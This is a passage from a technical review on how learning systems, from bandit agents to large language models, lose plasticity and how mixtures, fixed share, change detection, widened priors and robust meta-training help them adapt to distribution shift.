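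If the learning rate is part of the problem, developers can change it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes never lowering it during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tries to reduce sharpness directly. The harm also depends on how the switch to fine-tuning is made, not only on the pretrained weights. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtrained models deteriorated less if training moved gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one, or if the fine-tuning data still included some pretraining text.

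Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For a billion-parameter model with fairly long pretraining, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the best base model. A setting of 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so a developer who compared only the base models would have chosen one that adapts less well.

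### From small networks to large models

Developers routinely fine-tune large pretrained models successfully, partly because these models usually go through only a few stages of further training. Dohare and colleagues' networks, which ended up no better than linear ones, were trained on thousands of tasks, and the researchers note that plasticity loss "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks".

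Their tasks also changed abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the environment changes gradually. However, Dohare and colleagues saw clear losses in a slowly changing problem, though their network had only five hidden units.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested the effect of size most directly, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. They used a copy so that the main model would never be trained on Vietnamese.

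At first, practice with other languages generally made Vietnamese easier to learn, especially for the larger models. Eventually it made Vietnamese harder. This turning point came right after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the number of language blocks before the turn is roughly

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}.$$

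A network with ten times as many parameters thus reaches the turn after only 6.7 times as many tokens. The formula predicts a turn after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. This agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found that the 1B model became harder to fine-tune beyond 2.5 trillion tokens but a 7B model did not up to 3 trillion. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because OLMo's training did not cycle through languages and the two studies measured different things. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so the loss doesn't require abrupt switches between languages.

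The internal signs were again inconsistent. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model, which was losing plasticity faster, had no similar rise in nearly inactive units after its fifth cycle.

Developers routinely fine-tune Llama-3-8B, even though its 15 trillion tokens of pretraining took it well past the 10 trillion or so at which the formula puts its turning point. Fine-tuning can still work past the turning point because that is where the model's ability to learn new material peaks. For the model with 27 million parameters, the formula puts the peak at about 90 billion tokens, but only after 320 billion did the model learn Vietnamese less efficiently than it had after its first cycle. That test compared the model with an earlier version of itself, not with an untrained network, which would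 know nothing about language. A large model can therefore have lost some plasticity and still be a much better starting point than random weights, so successful fine-tuning doesn't show that its plasticity is intact. To check, a developer would have to fine-tune an earlier version of the same model on the same data and compare the two.

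## Methods for keeping fast learning while limiting the damage of a shift

A network that can still learn may start with the wrong bias. One protection is to give a second, broader model a small share of the prior. This has almost no downside for a learner that only makes predictions.

### What a broad fallback costs

Suppose a narrow model $N$ fits the original environment closely, while a broad model $B$ copes with many environments. Let $N(x)$ and $B(x)$ be the probabilities they give to the whole sequence of observations $x$. A mixture that gives the broad model a weight of $w$ assigns the sequence the probability

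$$M(x) = (1-w)\,N(x) + w\,B(x).$$

Neither term can be negative, so $M(x)$ is at least as large as each term alone. Taking logarithms gives two limits on the mixture's total surprise:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{N(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{1-w}, \qquad \log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{B(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

With $w = 0.01$, the mixture loses at most 0.015 bits in total compared with the narrow model, and 6.6 bits compared with the broad one, over the learner's whole life. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) proves the same limit for any number of models, with no assumption about where the data come from.

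A narrow forager always expects 99 per cent of red berries to be safe, while a broad one starts from a Beta(1,1) prior and learns the rate as it eats. The table shows how many more bits of surprise each accumulates over 100 berries than a forager that knows the true rate.

| Forager | 99 of 100 berries safe | 50 of 100 berries safe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 233 |
| Broad | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixture with $w = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 9.7 |

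The mixture keeps nearly all of the narrow forager's advantage in the original environment and avoids nearly all of its loss in the new one. The choice of $w$ isn't critical either. If a shift has probability $q$, the average of the two limits is lowest when $w = q$, but even $w = 0.5$ loses at most one bit compared with either model. (Soft architectural biases work on a similar principle, with a penalty in place of $w$.)

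### Why acting costs more

A predictor observes every outcome regardless of its prediction, but an agent may have to give up reward to get the evidence that would increase the weight on its broad model.

The pessimistic agent described earlier has a Beta(2,18) prior, and its lever now pays 0.9 while a safe alternative pays 0.5. With Thompson sampling, it took about 26,000 steps on average to try the lever. If 1 per cent of its prior goes to a Beta(1,1) fallback, about one draw in 200 is above 0.5, so the first pull comes after about 200 steps on average. An agent that lives for only 100 steps still has just a 40 per cent chance of trying the lever at all, and a win on the first pull raises the chance of pulling again to only about 4 per cent per step.

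With a larger fallback, $w = 0.2$, the agent first pulls the lever sooner, after about ten steps. But if the lever still yields 0.1, as it did in the original environment, the agent at first loses an average of 0.04 per step by testing it, compared with 0.002 when $w = 0.01$. Under Simchowitz and colleagues' bound, moving 1 per cent of the prior to a broad model can reduce Thompson sampling's reward in the original environment by up to 2 units over 10 steps. This limit grows with the square of the horizon, whereas the 0.015-bit limit for prediction stays constant.

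The limits in bits also give no protection against a mistake that can't be undone, such as eating a deadly berry.

The learner also has to run every model in the mixture at every step, so a thousand models take about a thousand times as much computation as one. Someone has to build or train the broad model beforehand, too.

### Sharing weight after every observation

A fallback model set up only once, at the start, works badly if the environment changes later. Suppose the main model predicts that 99 per cent of red berries are safe, the fallback predicts 50 per cent, and both start with equal weight. While the main model is right, each berry adds an average of 0.919 bits of evidence in its favour, so after 1,000 berries the fallback is about 919 bits behind. If half of the berries then become poisonous, the fallback gains an average of 2.33 bits per berry and needs about 395 berries to catch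 up.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with this problem through an algorithm called fixed share. It prevents any model from falling too far behind. Suppose there are $K$ models, and model $i$ has weight $p_i$ and gives the latest observation $x$ the probability $P_i(x)$. The algorithm first applies Bayes' rule,

$$v_i = \frac{p_i P_i(x)}{\sum_j p_j P_j(x)},$$

and then redistributes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally. The compact form in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) is

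$$p_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With two models and $\alpha = 0.01$, no weight can fall below 0.005. In the berry example, the second model's weight settles at about 0.01 during a long run of safe berries. After the change, two poisonous berries in quick succession are enough to put it ahead, so the switch takes about four berries instead of 395.

The price has a simple form. Compare the algorithm with a forecaster that knows in advance which model to use at each of $T$ steps and switches between models $s$ times. Koolen and de Rooij's version of the bound, in bits, is

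$$(s+1)\log_2 K + s\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-1-s)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Each switch adds $\log_2 K$ bits for identifying the new model and $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits for the switch itself. Each step without a switch adds $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ bits. The table shows these amounts for two models, with totals for 1,000 steps and four switches.

| $\alpha$ | Bits per switch | Bits per step without a switch | Total bits |
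|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.0 | 0.0014 | 46 |
| 0.004 | 9.0 | 0.0058 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 0.0145 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.152 | 170 |

The best $\alpha$ is the true frequency of switches, here four in 999. Being wrong by a factor of two or three hardly matters in this example, but an $\alpha$ that is far too high keeps adding to the loss for as long as the algorithm runs. *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* (Bousquet) shows how to tune $\alpha$ automatically for the same extra loss as estimating the bias of a coin, roughly five bits over 1,000 steps. The memory this takes grows with the number of steps. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) reports a proof that no algorithm can have better guarantees than fixed share on all time intervals.

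Here too, acting is more expensive. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) extends fixed share to an agent that pays up to $D$ whenever it changes its action. Over any interval of at most $\tau$ steps, its regret with $N$ options is at most

$$\sqrt{16\,D\,\tau\ln(N\tau)}.$$

With two options and $D = 1$, this is about 1,260 units over 10,000 steps. If the interval is only 50 steps, the algorithm never switches, because the penalty for switching is too large relative to what the agent could gain in that time. The algorithm also observes the reward every option would have given, so the bound doesn't include the losses from exploring.

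Fixed share can switch only among the models it has. If none of them describes the new environment, it moves towards the least bad one, like any other Bayesian mixture. It also spreads the shared weight evenly, so if an old environment returns after a long absence, the algorithm does not favour the model that worked there before.

### Choosing a learning rate

Many learners keep no list of models. They maintain one estimate and move it a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new observation:

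$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + \eta\,(x-\hat x).$$

If the true average jumps, a fraction $(1-\eta)^n$ of the error remains after $n$ observations. Covering 90 per cent of the jump takes 45 observations with $\eta = 0.05$ and four with $\eta = 0.5$.

The faster learner also follows noise more closely. If each observation has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an update multiplies the old variance $V$ by $(1-\eta)^2$ and adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$. The variance therefore settles where

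$$V = (1-\eta)^2V + \eta^2\sigma^2, \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2.$$

The long-run variance of the estimate is $0.026\,\sigma^2$ for the slow learner and $0.33\,\sigma^2$ for the fast one, 13 times as much. If a lever's average reward is 0.9, one loss cuts the fast learner's estimate from 0.9 to 0.45, below a safe alternative worth 0.5. The slow learner's estimate would fall below 0.5 only after 12 losses in a row.

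Whether a fast or slow learner does better depends on how often the environment changes. Suppose a lever's pay rate jumps between 0.9 and 0.2. If it jumps every 1,000 pulls, a step size of about 0.06 gives the lowest average squared error. If it jumps every 20 pulls, the best step size is about 0.36. The step size is thus a bias about how quickly things change, and one that fits one environment can be wrong in another.

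Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, saw this trade-off in a bandit whose rewards changed every 100 steps. At each change, the best arm became one that never gave a reward. They tuned the step size of a standard learning algorithm between 0 and 2. The best value was usually between 0.7 and 1.5, which let the algorithm abandon the previously best arm quickly but also made it settle on mediocre arms after a lucky reward.

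Their alternative multiplies each update by the probability with which the agent chose that arm. For the same surprise, the update is therefore nine times as large for an arm the agent chooses 90 per cent of the time as for one it chooses 10 per cent of the time. The agent quickly drops a favoured arm that starts to fail, but needs more evidence before it adopts a new one. On a seven-armed bandit, the method fell behind the standard algorithm at first and then overtook it. With many arms it did worse, because the agent sometimes failed to settle on a new arm in time.

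The rule suits an environment where the favourite arm fails whenever anything important changes. If the favourite stayed good and some neglected arm became better, the agent would rarely try that arm and would learn little when it did.

### Detecting a change

Instead of using one learning rate all the time, a learner can update slowly while nothing seems to have changed and restart from a broad prior when a detector raises an alarm. A standard detector keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero:

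$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_n)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_n)}\right).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total $S_n$ reaches a threshold of $h$ bits. Because $S_n$ can't fall below zero, a long stable period doesn't build up a negative total that later evidence of a change must first cancel.

Suppose the detector watches for a fall in a lever's pay rate from 0.9 to 0.2. Each loss adds 3 bits to a running total and each win subtracts 2.2. After a real fall, the total grows by an average of 1.97 bits per pull, so it reaches a threshold of 10 bits in a little over five pulls. But four losses in a row trigger the alarm even when nothing has changed. A standard result guarantees an average of at least $2^h$ observations before a false alarm, which is 1,024 pulls when the threshold $h$ is 10. If the lever changes once in 10,000 pulls, that guarantee still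 allows about ten false alarms for each real change.

Making the guarantee against false alarms ten times stronger takes another 3.3 bits of evidence. This delays detection by fewer than two pulls for a fall from 0.9 to 0.2, but by about 52 pulls for a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Detection therefore works best on large, abrupt changes. For small changes, the designer must accept either long delays or frequent false alarms.

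A false alarm does harm by making the learner discard a bias that was still correct. If the confident agent restarts from the neutral prior with 100 pulls left and can't return to a lever it abandons, it loses an average of 4.4 units on a good lever. The loss arises because the restarted agent may leave that lever, which it would otherwise almost never do. Nikishin and colleagues reset their agents on a schedule, which requires no detector but also interrupts agents that are doing well.

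The designer of the detector above must specify what kind of change to look for. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) builds a detector on a version of fixed share that covers infinitely many models, so the designer doesn't have to list a few possible new environments. But no detector can find a change in something the agent doesn't observe. If the agent never pulls a lever, $S_n$ never changes, however much the lever has improved.

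### Widening a learned prior

A system that learns its prior from earlier tasks can become overconfident simply because it has seen too few of them. Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, correct for this by widening the prior. Their method estimates the parameters of each earlier task, uses the average as the prior's centre and the spread as its covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, and then replaces that matrix with

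$$\hat\Sigma + wI,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $w$ is now the amount of widening. This increases the variance by the same amount in every direction, including directions in which the earlier tasks hardly differed.

For example, suppose a learner estimates a single parameter that varied around 0 with a variance of 0.04 in earlier tasks, and each observation has noise of variance 1. Widening the prior raises its variance to 0.25. The table gives the expected squared error of the learner's estimate.

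| New task | Observations | Learned prior | Widened prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original distribution | 4 | 0.034 | 0.073 |
| From the original distribution | 100 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| True parameter is 2 | 4 | 2.98 | 1.06 |
| True parameter is 2 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.015 |

Widening the prior doubles the error on a familiar task after four observations, but the difference nearly disappears after 100. On the unfamiliar task, the widened prior has lower error from the start, and after 100 observations its error is about a tenth of the original prior's.

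Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a simulated service that recommends products to a series of customers. Thompson sampling without a learned prior had 32 per cent higher regret than their method. (They report this figure for 200 customers, although their list of settings gives 100.) The comparison doesn't show how much the widening contributed, because it included no version with a learned but unwidened prior. Their method also did slightly better than an agent that was supposed to know the true prior. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to widening and partly to errors in computing that agent's prior.

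Their theory assumes that all tasks, old and new, come from the same normal distribution, so widening is meant to correct estimation errors, not to prepare for a shift. It may still help with a moderate shift, as in the table. For the guarantee to hold, the system must first explore on the order of $H^2n^2$ tasks, where each task consists of $n$ episodes of $H$ steps. For the simulation's 200 episodes of five steps, this is about a million tasks, although the method worked after far fewer.

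A system can also keep several possible priors and learn which one applies. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-armed bandit in which one arm is usually better, but the agent doesn't know which. For each task, the agent draws a prior according to its current beliefs, uses it throughout the task and then updates its beliefs. In simulations, its regret came close to that of an agent that knew the right prior. But the method assumes that the right prior never changes, so after many tasks the agent can be as slow to reconsider as the two-model forager was after 1,000 berries. A fixed-share step between tasks would be a natural remedy.

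If an expert knows something about the new task, the system can move its prior as well as widen it. Mäkinen and colleagues ask an expert to judge which earlier tasks have a similar causal mechanism, and use the answers to choose the prior's centre. For a new group of diabetes patients, a doctor might recognise that the problem is a poor response to insulin before the system has any data on these patients. Mäkinen and colleagues report less negative transfer in simulations and in predictions for new diseases. The method requires an earlier task with a similar mechanism.

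### Training against shifted tasks

Meta-training normally minimises average regret over the training tasks. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train agents for the worst case among similar task distributions. If $p$ is the training distribution, they look for a strategy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\min_\pi\; \max_{q:\,D(p,q)\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,\mathcal{T})\big],$$

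where $\mathcal{T}$ is a task and $D$ measures how far the shifted distribution $q$ is from $p$. In practice, training alternates between improving the agent and giving more weight to tasks on which it adapts badly. The larger $\epsilon$ is, the more different $q$ may be.

They also analyse a simple search problem that makes the trade-off easy to calculate. An agent has to find a hidden goal and can check one place per episode. Once it finds the goal, it returns there every time. If it checks place $g$ with probability $d(g)$ while exploring, it needs an average of $1/d(g)$ episodes to find a goal there. To minimise the average number of episodes over a task distribution $p$, it should make $d(g)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$.

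Suppose there are 100 squares, and most training goals are in ten familiar ones. The table shows how many episodes the best exploration strategy needs for different mixtures of training goals.

| Training goals outside the familiar squares | Episodes to find a familiar goal | Episodes to find any other goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Never finds it |
| 1% | 13 | 389 |
| 10% | 20 | 180 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 |
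| 90% (all squares equally likely) | 100 | 100 |

An agent trained with 1 per cent of goals outside the familiar squares needs 201 episodes on average if a shift puts half of all goals outside them. Robust training that allows for a shift of this size produces the strategy in the 50 per cent row, which needs 80. But if no shift occurs, the robust agent needs 41 episodes on average and the ordinary one 17.

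Since nobody knows in advance how large the shift will be, Ajay and colleagues train several agents, each for a different shift size $\epsilon$. After the shift, the system uses Thompson sampling to choose among the agents, treating them as the arms of a bandit, and gradually finds the one that gets the most reward. This resembles a mixture of narrow and broad models, except that the system has to use real attempts to find out which agent is best.

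They tested the method on four simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot to an unknown target and moving through unknown wind. The system had 250 rounds to choose an agent, and each round consisted of one or more attempts at a task. Three standard meta-learning methods received the same 250 rounds for further training. The new method matched or beat them at every size of shift, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. It lost no performance on the original task distribution. A single agent trained for very large shifts did worse when the shift was small, so avoiding that loss depends on having time to choose an agent.

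The method assumes that the shift stays the same while the system chooses. An agent that faces only ten tasks before conditions change again can't use 250 rounds. The shifted training tasks also come from reweighting the original ones or from a learned model of how they vary. In the navigation task, this model produced targets further away than any in the original training set. It couldn't produce a robot with a damaged leg, because only the target had varied in the original tasks.

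### More varied training tasks

Designers can also choose a wider range of training tasks themselves. In the search problem, this moves the agent down the table, as robust training does. The first small amount of variety helps most. An agent trained with no unusual goals never finds one. Making 1 per cent of the training goals unusual lets it find every goal, and raises the search time for familiar goals only from 10 episodes to 13. Going from 10 to 50 per cent doubles the search time for familiar goals and cuts it by only a third for unusual ones.

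A little variety in training also helped Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents a great deal, but not their maze agents. The search problem assumes that an agent has the best possible strategy for its training tasks. A real agent may instead keep a simpler habit that earns nearly as much reward, such as going to the usual corner.

More varied tasks can also make learning worthwhile where a fixed habit used to be best, as in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, but only if the agent lives long enough to benefit from exploring. If designers add tasks that take longer to learn without extending the agent's lifetime, a fixed habit may still be the best strategy.

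Variety prepares an agent for the kinds of differences its designers thought to include, such as new linear rules for Raventós and colleagues' transformers. The goal stayed in one place in every training task for the search table, so agents from every row, even the last, keep returning to the square where they first found it. That habit fails if the goal starts to move between episodes.
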